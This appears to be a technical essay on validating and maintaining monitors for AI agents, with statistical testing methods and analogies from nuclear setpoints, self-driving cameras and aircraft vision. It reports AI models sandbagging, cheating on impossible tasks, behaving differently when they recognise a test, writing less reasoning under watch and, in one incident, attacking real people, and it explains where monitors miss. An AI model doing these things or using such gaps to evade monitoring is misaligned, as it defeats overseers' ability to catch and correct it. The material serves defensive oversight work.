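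The false alarm rate needs its own test. Showing that it is below 0.5% takes 598 harmless runs without a single false alarm. Harmless runs are easy to find because they make up nearly all of an agent's runs.

### Where the cases come from

All these numbers hold only if the test cases are independent and resemble the dangers the monitor will encounter. A hundred rewordings of one attack are not independent, so they should be counted as closer to one case than to a hundred.

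It is harder to make the test cases resemble real attacks, because a developer usually has no real examples of its agent causing serious harm and so writes or generates synthetic ones. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the "attack policy" that produced them. This monitor would have a better than even chance of passing the 299-case test for a 99% catch rate if the test used the attacks that were easiest to catch, but would almost certainly fail a 103-case test for 90% if it used the hardest.

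Testing more cases from the same generator narrows the statistical uncertainty about one kind of attack but adds nothing about the others. A developer can do better by using several generators, testing each with enough cases, and judging the monitor by its lowest result. This still does not cover attacks that none of the generators produces, and AISI says that showing synthetic attacks represent real ones is an unsolved problem.

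Real cases, when available, are a useful supplement. AISI used examples that staff had identified by hand to estimate how often a monitor missed cheating in AISI's own evaluations. It still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Hand-picked examples are also biased, because people find obvious cheating more easily than subtle cheating, and a monitor may well do the same.

### How often to test

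A monitor that passes its test on Monday may stop working on Tuesday. Suppose such losses occur at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and the developer tests every T days. The chance of a loss between two tests is then about λT. On average the loss comes halfway through the interval, so the monitor is out of service for T/2 days before anyone knows. Its share of time unknowingly out of service is therefore

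λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2

This approximation comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, which uses it for safety functions that rarely have to act. With one loss per 500 days, the monitor is out of service without anyone knowing 3% of the time if it is tested monthly and 0.7% if it is tested weekly.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

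- Losses occur at a constant rate, and λT is small. For yearly tests the formula gives 36.5%, but the exact figure is 29%.
- A lost function stays lost until a test reveals it.
- Every test reveals every loss.
- The developer repairs the monitor, or stops relying on it, as soon as it fails a test.

The assumption that every test reveals every loss is the least realistic for AI monitors. Suppose the weekly test uses only English transcripts and can reveal just 80% of possible losses, while a full evaluation every 180 days reveals the rest. The share of time out of service becomes

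(0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 90) / 500 = 4.2%

or six times the 0.7% that weekly testing seemed to promise. Running the weekly test every day instead would reduce this only to 3.7%. Running the full evaluation every 90 days would reduce it to 2.4%. Once the cheap test is fairly frequent, the losses it cannot detect account for most of the time out of service, so the developer gains more by widening the test than by repeating it.

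The rate λ is also hard to know. Houghton's count of oil-loss failures across thousands of transmitters gives roughly one per 300 transmitter-years if all of them were in service throughout. A developer with one monitor has no such record. If the monitor has run for 300 days without a loss, the true rate could still be as high as one per 100 days at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning that gave 29 cases. At that rate, the monitor would be out of service about 15% of the time with monthly tests and 3.5% with weekly tests. A new monitor therefore needs frequent tests until it has an operating history.

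Losses in AI monitors are unlikely to occur at a constant rate, since many will come with a retrained model or a new tool. Testing whenever such a change is made avoids waiting for the next scheduled test. The specifications that justify annual calibration also require testing after a replacement, repair or modification before the system counts as operable, except where the test needs a running reactor. An AI developer would rarely need a similar exception, because it can test a new model before releasing it.

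Frequent tests must also not fail a healthy monitor too often. A monitor that catches 98% of dangerous runs would fail a weekly 29-case test in 44% of weeks if no misses were allowed, and its operators would soon learn to ignore the result. If the weekly test used 103 cases and allowed five misses, the same monitor would fail about once a year.

### How a full monitorability evaluation works

Engineers calibrate a pressure transmitter by applying a known pressure. Testing a monitor that reads a model's reasoning similarly requires a large set of tasks in which the developer can establish what the model did without relying on the monitor. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) describes such a suite, built by OpenAI, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The suite measures the watched model and the monitor together, so if a model reasons accurately in French and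 the monitor can't read French, Guan and colleagues count the model as unmonitorable by that monitor.

The suite establishes the right answer in three ways:

- *Intervention evaluations* change something in the model's instructions and compare its behavior with and without the change. In one, the instructions for a cybersecurity test warn that developers will not deploy a model that shows advanced knowledge. If the model then gives more wrong answers, the warning must be the cause, and the monitor should find signs of it in the reasoning. One model wrote that it should choose option C "to be wrong".
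- *Process evaluations* use problems with only a few possible routes to the solution, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor should be able to find one of these routes in the reasoning.
- *Outcome-property evaluations* use tasks where the result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program still passes every automatic check, the model must have tampered with something. The monitor should find evidence of this.

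A model's answers vary from run to run, which complicates intervention evaluations. If a hint raises the share of runs in which a model chooses option B from 30% to 60%, the hint accounts for about half of the B answers, but nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore measure the monitor over many runs of the same question. They also tell the monitor in every run that the model received the hint, even when it did not, so that the monitor's instructions are the same with and without the hint and only the model's record differs.

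Their measure, g-mean², is the catch rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes. A monitor that flags a random half of cases scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. A common alternative, the F1 score, ignores correctly passed harmless cases. If 90 of 100 test cases are dangerous, a monitor that flags all 100 has an F1 score of 0.95, even though it doesn't distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones.

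The F1 score also changes with the mix of cases. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of dangerous cases and 99% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.99 when the two are equally common, but only 0.66 when there are 100 harmless cases for each dangerous one. Its g-mean² is 0.98 for both mixes. This matters for comparisons because models differ in how often they misbehave.

G-mean² alone, though, is not enough for an operability rule. The coding monitor's specification allows a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, which gives a g-mean² of 0.896. A monitor that catches 95% but flags 5% of harmless runs scores slightly higher, at 0.903, but would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 100. The developer should use g-mean² to compare models and check the two rates separately against the specification.

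Averages over the whole suite also hide weak spots. OpenAI found its models very monitorable in general but hardly monitorable at all on Scruples, a test of whether the monitor can recognize reasoning about pleasing the user.

Guan and colleagues also tested their evaluation suite. They rewarded models during training for hiding things in their reasoning, and the evaluations detected the resulting loss of monitorability. Any developer can do the same. Until a surveillance test has failed a deliberately damaged monitor or input, no one has shown that it can detect damage.

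The outcome-property evaluations are the most relevant to an operability rule, because their target is often the misbehavior itself. In one common form, the developer gives an agent an ordinary main task and a secret side task, and shows the monitor only the main one. The developer sets the alarm threshold on innocent runs, for example so that the monitor flags 5% of them, then measures how often the agent completes the side task without an alarm. Runs in which the agent tries the side task and fails need to be treated separately, because counting them as successes for the monitor would make it look better than it is. An agent that writes openly about its secret task is also easier to catch, so a high catch rate may be weak evidence that the monitor would catch an agent that hides the task well.

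### Wrong labels

Testing a monitor with known cases works only if the answers are really known. In the impossible coding task, for example, a developer might require a program one-tenth the length of an existing solution. But if a person wrote that solution to be readable, a model that writes very compact code may meet the limit honestly, and the test will wrongly label the run as cheating. If the limit is absurdly short, the model may treat it as a typo, raise it and explain why, and people will disagree about whether that was cheating.

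Suppose a test contains 100 runs labeled as cheating, but 20 of them are actually honest. A monitor flags 76 of the 80 runs that did cheat and none of the honest ones. Its true catch rate is 95%, but the test measures it as 76%, so the developer takes a good monitor out of service.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. Suppose 100 runs contain cheating, but the automatic check used to label them detects only 80. The monitor flags 76 of these 80 and only 4 of the other 20, because whatever hid the cheating from the check also hid it from the monitor. The test gives a detection rate of 95%, although the monitor caught only 80% of the runs with cheating.

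Strict requirements leave almost no room for labeling errors. In a 299-case test for a 99% catch rate, one miss is enough to fail, and if 1% of the cases are mislabeled, even a perfect monitor will appear to miss about three. A person should therefore read every miss before the result counts. But reading only the misses would bias the measured catch rate upward, because it can remove misses but not add them. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the runs the monitor flagged and of those labeled harmless, without seeing the labels.

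### Models that recognize a test

An agent may notice that it is in a live test and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

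A model can suspect a test and still act as it would otherwise, so the 96% figure does not mean that 96% of the results are worthless. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from sensitivity to it. Anthropic came closer to measuring sensitivity in its own audit. Using tools that read the model's internal activations, it linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts. As cheema points out, this does not show how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

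A small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task.

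If an effect like this is common, cases for testing a monitor become scarce. Collecting 29 would take about 85 runs at a cheating rate of 34% and over 400 at 7%. The remaining cases may also be unusual, since they come from runs in which the model either failed to notice the test or cheated anyway. The measured catch rate then applies to an agent that believes someone is watching. It could be too high if the agent hides its cheating less skillfully when it thinks nothing is at stake, or too low if the agent writes less for the monitor to read.

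Bad behavior in a test still counts as evidence, so a monitor must not treat "this is only a test" in a transcript as a sign that the run is harmless. Seeded cases should include dangerous runs that contain this remark. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI security test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so.

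To check whether the monitor does better on cases that look like tests, the developer can run matched cases with and without signs of a test, such as invented company names or unusually tempting instructions. If the monitor catches 97 of 100 cases with the signs and 88 of 100 without them, the lower figure is the better guide to real use. The comparison covers only the signs the developer knows about and can remove.

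The developer can also test the monitor without a live agent, by copying a real transcript from ordinary work and inserting a dangerous step and matching reasoning. No agent can change its behavior in response to the test, but the inserted reasoning may not resemble what the agent would have written, which is the problem AISI found with synthetic attacks. The monitor is often a language model and may also recognize a test, so the developer should place these transcripts unmarked in the monitor's ordinary queue.

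OpenAI's suite also includes neutral evaluations, in which the model does normal work and the monitor has to identify something about it, such as which method the model used. A model has less reason to change its behavior in these tests, and developers can run them even when models rarely misbehave. OpenAI leaves open how well the results predict whether a monitor would catch real misconduct. If the neutral score falls, developers have good reason to investigate the monitor, but a steady score does not show what share of dangerous runs it would catch.

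## Watching the inputs between tests

A loss that only the full evaluation every 180 days can reveal goes unnoticed for 90 days on average. Between evaluations, the developer can check whether the monitor's inputs have changed since the last one, or whether two monitors still agree as often as they did then.

### Comparing recent inputs with tested ones

One way to look for drift is to choose a number that software can compute for every input and compare its recent values with those in the test. For a camera, this could be an image's average brightness, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Let F(x) be the share of tested images with a brightness of x or less, and G(x) the same share of recent images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two:

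D = max |F(x) − G(x)|, taken over all values of x

D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose the developer has 1,000 tested images and 200 recent ones, and the gap is largest at a brightness of 60. If 10% of the tested images and 25% of the recent ones have a brightness of 60 or less, D is 0.15.

Some gap will appear by chance even if nothing has changed. With *n* tested and *m* recent images, chance alone produces a distance above the following limit with a probability of about α:

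limit = √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m) / (nm))

For α = 1%, the limit here is 1.63 × 0.077 = 0.126. The measured value of 0.15 exceeds it, so the images have probably become darker. A developer who runs this comparison daily should expect a false alarm about every 100 days.

The limit falls as the number of images grows. With only 20 recent images it is 0.37, so the comparison can detect only drastic changes. With 100,000 images in each set it is 0.007, and the shift caused by a trivial change in the weather will exceed it. A large sample therefore needs a second limit, based on how far the inputs can shift before the monitor's measured performance drops. The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Two hundred consecutive video frames show almost the same scene, so the developer should spread the sample over many trips or days.

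SafeML, a method introduced by Aslansefat and colleagues, uses distances of this kind to judge whether a classifier's inputs still resemble its training data. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, applied it to a simulated convoy in which automated vehicles follow a human driver and read speed limits from traffic signs. For each image, the software does the following:

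1. It measures the distance between the image and the training data, separately for red, green and blue.
2. It draws many random samples and counts how often their distance from the training data is at least as large. This share is the p-value.
3. It marks the classifier's answer as unreliable if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or less, and the vehicle falls back to adaptive cruise control.

An image can fail on any of three colors, so this rule could reject up to 3% of images that have nothing wrong with them.

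Arshadizadeh and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance instead of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For a single number such as brightness, it equals the area between the curves F and G and measures how far the values have moved on average. If a tenth of recent images are darker than any tested image, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance may be the same whether they are slightly too dark or completely black, but the Wasserstein distance is larger if they are black.

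### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, follows one number from day to day and is good at detecting small, lasting changes. Suppose two monitors read every run of a coding agent. The second has a lower alarm threshold, so some disagreement is normal. In the weeks after both passed their tests, they agreed on 96% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point from day to day. The chart keeps a running sum:

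Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (96 − xₜ) − k)

Here xₜ is the percentage of runs on which the monitors agree on day *t*, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the drop that the developer wants to detect. The chart signals when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. To detect a drop of one point, the developer chooses k = 0.5 and h = 5. Each day then adds 95.5 minus that day's agreement to the sum, which is reset to zero whenever it would go negative. Without that floor, a run of good days could push the sum far below zero and hide a later drop.

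In this invented record, the true agreement rate falls to 95% on day 4:

| Day | Agreement (%) | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 95.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 96.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 94.8 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 95.3 | +0.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 94.0 | +1.5 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 95.8 | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 94.5 | +1.0 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 95.0 | +0.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 94.3 | +1.2 | 4.8 |
| 11 | 94.8 | +0.7 | 5.5 (signal) |

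The chart signals because the small deviations are consistently in the same direction, though no single day looks alarming. The lowest value is two standard deviations below normal, and a value that low occurs by chance about once in 44 days.

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of days until a signal:

N ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = d − k and b = h + 1.166

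where *d* is the true drop and *d*, *k* and *h* are all in standard deviations. If Δ is zero, N is about b². With d = 0, the formula gives the average time between false alarms.

| True agreement | Average days to a signal, h = 5 | Average days to a signal, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (no change) | 938 | 338 |
| 95.5% | 38 | 27 |
| 95% | 10 | 8 |
| 94% | 4 | 3 |

Lowering the limit from 5 to 4 means a one-point drop is detected about two days sooner, but false alarms become nearly three times as frequent. A rule that reacts only to a single day more than three standard deviations below normal is much slower. It takes 44 days on average to detect a one-point drop and gives a false alarm about every 740 days.

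The formula assumes that daily values are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. If users set different tasks on weekends and agreement dips every Saturday, the chart will give more false alarms than the table predicts. The developer can keep separate normal values for weekdays and weekends, but should not keep recalculating them from recent data, because they would then gradually shift with a slow loss and hide it.

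Agreement can also rise for a bad reason, for example when both monitors stop flagging anything. A second sum, which adds up deviations above 96%, covers this case. Running both sums roughly halves the time between false alarms, to about 470 days.

When the chart signals, the developer knows only that something has changed. A test with known cases can then show whether the monitor still performs its function.

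### What these methods cannot see

An input's meaning can change while its distribution stays the same, which leaves the distance between the old and new distributions near zero. A camera knocked a few degrees to one side may record images as bright and sharp as before but no longer cover the lane it should watch. An agent may write as much reasoning as before, in the same vocabulary, after the reasoning has stopped reflecting how it makes decisions.

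Changes to rare inputs are also hard to detect, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can't exceed the share of inputs that changed. If one run in 1,000 is dangerous and every dangerous run starts to look different, the distance rises by at most 0.001. Even comparing two sets of 100,000 runs would miss this change, although it affects the runs the monitor is meant to catch.

Checking the watched system's output for consistency can reveal some losses that input statistics miss. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested this on a simulated car with a camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians. Their monitor required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 meters with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In one run, low sun saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the network stopped detecting a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The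 monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

The network broke the rule in 31 of 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. In the other two, the network steadily and confidently labeled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so a rule about confidence did not trigger. The score of 29 out of 31 also somewhat overstates the monitor's performance, because Yang and Wang counted failures using the same rule that the monitor enforced. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

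Alarms based on input statistics can also go off for harmless changes. A slightly tinted lens cover shifts the colors of every image, but the system may detect pedestrians just as well through it. Only comparing the shift with the system's actual errors can show whether it matters.

### Tesla's check on its own cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises, and it uses only cameras to sense the road. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

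NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a "degradation detection system" that Tesla introduced by software update when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. The system is an operability check on the cameras, meant to detect when their images are no longer good enough and to warn the driver in time.

NHTSA identified nine crashes in reduced visibility, with one death and one reported injury. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in which the warning was missing or too late. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A consistency rule like Yang and Wang's might help when a vehicle vanishes from the system's output, but not when the vehicle never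 appeared there.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time.

Nine crashes show that the check can fail, but not how often it does. Calculating a catch rate would require knowing how many times the cameras were degraded, including the times no crash followed. Crash counts may also be too low, since NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data and labels could have led to under-reporting.

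In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the data needed to calculate a catch rate. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requires the numbers of correct and false detections and of correct and missed non-detections, the cut-off scores, and the time the system takes to recognize an obstruction to visibility and alert the driver after the obstruction first appears. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because even perfect detection of bad visibility is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

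Another request covers every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and each change's effect on missed detections. Without figures for both false and missed detections, nobody outside the company can tell whether a change improved the check or only made it report fewer detections.

The investigation became an engineering analysis in March 2026. Electrek (2026), a trade publication, calls this the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to its opening document (NHTSA, 2026). In August the case was still open, and NHTSA still called the problem an "alleged defect". NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about alert thresholds and the changes meant to reduce false detections (*Memo Granting IR Response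 Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

### Monitors for landing an aircraft by camera

NHTSA's file lacks a measured comparison between what a camera check flags and what the watched system gets wrong. An experiment from April 2026 provides one for aircraft. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small neural network to find the runway in images from a landing approach and gave it three monitors:

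- A position monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft is within the approach the network was designed for, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and with a roll of at most 10 degrees.
- An image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of the four is unusually high or low compared with the training images.
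- An internal monitor compares numbers from the network's last layer with the ranges they had when the network was right during training.

The training images showed 22 runways. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and an answer counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20% of the images.

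Together, the monitors rejected 48% of the images the network got wrong (the catch rate) and 39% of the images it got right (the false alarm rate). These false alarms made up 31% of all images. Rejecting images at random would give two equal rates, so the monitors did only a little better than chance. The image monitor alone had a catch rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 19%, so its alarms carried almost no information about the network's errors on these images. The internal monitor was more useful, with rates of 20% and 8%.

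Dario and colleagues then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness, each at three levels. The position monitor cannot detect any of this, because the aircraft's position stays the same. The table shows some of the results for the other two, again converted into rates:

| Images | Network wrong | Image monitor: catch rate / false alarm rate | Internal monitor: catch rate / false alarm rate |
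|---|---|---|---|
| Undegraded | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% / nearly 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

With medium frosted blur, the network made almost twice as many errors as usual, but the image monitor rejected barely more images than it did on the undegraded set. The blur evidently changed what the network could recognize without pushing any of the four properties far outside its usual range. Under mild noise, by contrast, the monitor rejected almost every image, although the network still handled 68% of the images correctly.

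The image monitor is useful in severe noise, where the network is wrong four times out of five and rejecting every image is reasonable. Dario and colleagues judge it effective because its purpose is to reject unfamiliar images, whether or not the network processes them correctly, and they argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable where such conditions are rare. But an operator who needs to know whether the network still works would need more information than these rejections provide. The internal monitor, which did best on undegraded images, caught only 6% of errors in severe noise. It examines the runways that the network reports, so it may have had little to examine when the network reported none.

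These monitors were deliberately simple, chosen to illustrate three approaches, and better ones may separate good images from bad more reliably. But Dario and colleagues conclude that theirs rejected too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

The image monitor's limits were based on how rare a value was in the training data. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) instead bases limits on measured performance. Kaakai and Raffi varied the brightness and blur of test images for a classifier that inspects welds in photographs from a Renault factory, and set the limits where the classifier's performance dropped sharply. LNE, a French testing institute, evaluated the resulting check on 11,000 images. The check detected 90% to 100% of the images with medium or strong disturbances, depending on the type of disturbance, but 21% to 32% of its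 alarms were for images with little or no disturbance.

LNE counted disturbed images rather than wrong verdicts on welds, so its figures do not measure how many errors the check would have prevented. A developer can set the limits where performance drops, as Kaakai and Raffi did, and then count how many of the system's errors the check catches, as in the landing study.

### Proxies for monitors that read text

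Language-model monitors have no equivalent of a light meter. A developer can follow a few numbers that may change when the input becomes less informative, each on its own CUSUM chart:

- *Length of reasoning*, measured as the median number of tokens per run for each kind of task. A drop may leave the monitor with less to read, as with the OpenAI agents that wrote less after being told about a monitor. It may also come from easier tasks or a more efficient model. The watched model writes this text itself, so a steady length is weak evidence that the content is still informative.
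- *Disagreement between monitors* that read different inputs, such as the chain of thought and the actions.
- *Share of flagged runs*. A sudden change in either direction deserves an investigation, but this number is the hardest of the three to interpret.

A falling alarm count is ambiguous because it mixes the behavior of the agent with the performance of the monitor. If *p* is the share of runs that are dangerous, then

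share flagged = p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

Suppose 20 of a company's 20,000 daily runs are dangerous, and the monitor has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It raises about 118 alarms a day, of which 18 are real. If the catch rate halves and nothing else changes, the count falls to about 109. Chance alone moves a count of this size by about 11 from one day to the next, so no one could tell from a single day's count that the catch rate had halved.

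Larger drops are easier to notice, but their cause is no easier to identify. If less informative reasoning lowers all the monitor's scores, both rates might fall by half, leaving 59 alarms a day. If an engineer instead fixes a formatting error that had caused half of the false alarms, the count falls to 68. The reviewers would have less work in both cases and might welcome the change.

The share of alarms that turn out to be real only partly helps to tell a repaired monitor from a degraded one. It rises from 15% to 26% after the repair, which is a good sign. But it stays at 15% after the loss of information, because real and false alarms fall in proportion, so reviewers who look only at this share would conclude that nothing had changed. Testing the monitor on known dangerous runs distinguishes the two cases quickly. Out of 29 such runs, the repaired monitor would miss about three and the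 degraded one about sixteen.

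## Setting the operability limit and the alarm threshold

A monitor that misses 16 of 29 known dangerous runs has failed its test, but a score close to the requirement is harder to judge. If a monitor must catch 90% of dangerous runs in use, a test score of 91% doesn't show that it will. The score may be partly luck, the monitor may get worse before the next test, and dangerous runs in real use may be harder to catch than test cases. The operability limit therefore has to be above 90%, and nuclear engineers have a method for working out how far above.

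### The nuclear setpoint method

A setpoint is the reading at which a plant's instrument triggers an automatic action, such as shutting down the reactor. It corresponds to a monitor's alarm threshold. Engineers start from the *analytical limit*, the value at which the plant's safety analysis assumes the action begins. No instrument is exact, so they place the setpoint some distance before this limit. NuScale Power's *NuScale Instrument Setpoint Methodology* (2018), for example, allows for errors in measuring the process, in the sensor and in the digital processing of its signal.

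NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard for calculating the distance. For each random error, engineers estimate a range that contains 95% of the errors, with 95% confidence. If they have too little data, they use a cautious bound and record their reasons. They then combine the errors:

allowance = √(e₁² + e₂² + …) + b

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are independent random errors, and *b* is the sum of the errors known to go in one direction. Independent errors rarely all reach their extremes in the same direction at once, so the formula combines them under the square root, which gives a smaller figure than simple addition. A known one-sided error never cancels out, so it counts in full. If some errors depend on each other, a Westinghouse method on file with the NRC adds those first and treats their total as a single error in the formula.

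Suppose a safety analysis assumes that the reactor shuts down when the pressure reaches 2,420 psi. The instrument has random errors of 3 psi for accuracy, 4 for calibration, 12 for drift between tests and 20 for the heat of an accident, and a one-sided error of 6. All these figures are invented. The allowance is √(9 + 16 + 144 + 400) + 6, or about 30 psi, whereas adding all five errors in full would give 45. The method then yields three values:

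- The *limiting trip setpoint* is 2,390 psi, the highest setting that still leaves the full allowance.
- The *nominal trip setpoint* is the setting the plant actually uses. It may be more cautious, for example 2,375 psi.
- The *allowable value* is the worst setting that a test may find before the plant must declare the instrument inoperable. One way to calculate it is to subtract only the errors that the test can't reveal, here the accident heat and the one-sided error. This gives 2,394 psi.

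The gap between the setpoint and the allowable value can be small at real plants. Salem Study System's *TS 3/4.3 — Instrumentation*, an unofficial study guide to the Salem plant in New Jersey, lists a high-pressure setpoint of 2,385 psi and an allowable value of 2,395 psi. The plant's low-flow shutdown, the kind that the leaking transmitters at Millstone delayed, has a setpoint of 90% of design flow and an allowable value of 89%.

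### As-found and as-left tolerances

When technicians test an instrument, they first record the setting at which it trips, then adjust it if necessary. NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, which approved a method from GE Hitachi in 2013, gives a formula for how far each of these settings may lie from the intended one:

as-found tolerance = √(accuracy² + calibration error² + drift²)

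as-left tolerance = √(accuracy² + calibration error²)

The as-left tolerance omits drift because the technicians have only just adjusted the instrument. With the invented errors above, the tolerances are 13 and 5 psi. A test can then have four outcomes:

| Setting found (psi) | What the plant does |
|---|---|
| 2,370 to 2,380 | Records the result |
| 2,362 to 2,388, but outside the range above | Resets the instrument to within 5 psi of 2,375 |
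| Below 2,362, or above 2,388 and up to 2,394 | Evaluates whether the instrument works properly before returning it to service |
| Above 2,394 | Declares the instrument inoperable immediately |

Many plants used to judge instruments by the allowable value alone. In this example, the setpoint could move by 19 psi without consequences, although expected errors account for only 13 psi. An instrument that moves further than predicted may still protect the plant today, but its behavior no longer matches the calculation, so nobody can predict its setpoint at the next test. In 2006, NRC staff took the position that plants must evaluate any instrument found outside a two-sided band, even if it has moved in the safe direction. The TSTF, the industry task force that drafted the new rules, wrote that the industry did not share the regulator's concern but accepted the change as a compromise.

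The band also has to be narrow. The NRC worried that some plants used as-left tolerances much larger than the adjustment required, which could hide a failing instrument.

The expected drift between tests depends on whether the drift is random. In an NRC example, a manufacturer allows for drift of 0.25% every six months, but the plant tests every 24 months. If the drift in each six-month period is independent, the square root of the sum of the squares gives a total of 0.5%. If the drift is always in the same direction, the total is 1%. The cautious choice is to use the smaller figure for the as-found tolerance, since a wide band can hide a fault, and the larger figure for the allowance before the analytical limit.

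The assumption that drift is random can fail badly, as it did when the Rosemount transmitters lost oil. A transmitter that drifted by 0.25% a month in one direction would be off by 6% after 24 months, while the formula for random drift would predict 1.2%. The NRC's guidance for plants that want to manage their own setpoints therefore requires evidence from tests and field data that each instrument's drift is random.

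### A 96% limit for an AI monitor

The same method can set the operability limit for the coding monitor. Suppose the safety analysis needs the monitor to catch 90% of dangerous runs, which corresponds to the analytical limit. The developer allows for four errors:

| Error | Allowance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in which cases the test happens to include | 0.02 | Calculation, for 260 cases |
| Drift before the next test | 0.03 | Judgment, until there are many past tests |
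| Variation between test sets | 0.02 | Measurement, if the developer has several sets |
| Test cases that are easier than real dangers | 0.02 | Judgment |

The first three count as independent random errors, so they combine to √(0.02² + 0.03² + 0.02²) = 0.041. The fourth goes in only one direction, so it is added in full, which brings the total to 0.061. The monitor must therefore score about 96% to count as operable. In a test of 260 cases, it may miss at most ten.

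The first allowance covers the spread of a measured percentage. For a monitor that scores 96%, it is 1.645 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 260) = 0.02. The factor 1.645 is the number of standard deviations for a one-sided 95% confidence bound. The other two random errors have to be estimated at the same confidence level, or the formula would combine unlike quantities.

This limit is much stricter than a requirement to score 90%. The monitor in the one-page specification scored 94% in its weakest band, so it would be inoperable if the agent's safety depended on catching 90% of dangerous runs in use. A monitor that catches 96% of cases like those in the test would pass just over half the time. One that catches 97% would pass 84% of the time, and one that catches 98% would pass about 59 times in 60.

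A developer who finds the limit too strict can lower it by reducing the errors, starting with the largest. Quadrupling the test cases would halve the sampling error but lower the limit only from 96.1% to 95.7%. Halving the drift allowance, perhaps by testing more often, would lower it to 95.2%.

The calculation without drift gives 94.8%, the minimum score for a monitor to have been adequate on the day of the test. A monitor that scores 95.5% was therefore adequate that day but has too little margin for drift before the next scheduled test. The allowable value and the limiting trip setpoint differ for the same reason.

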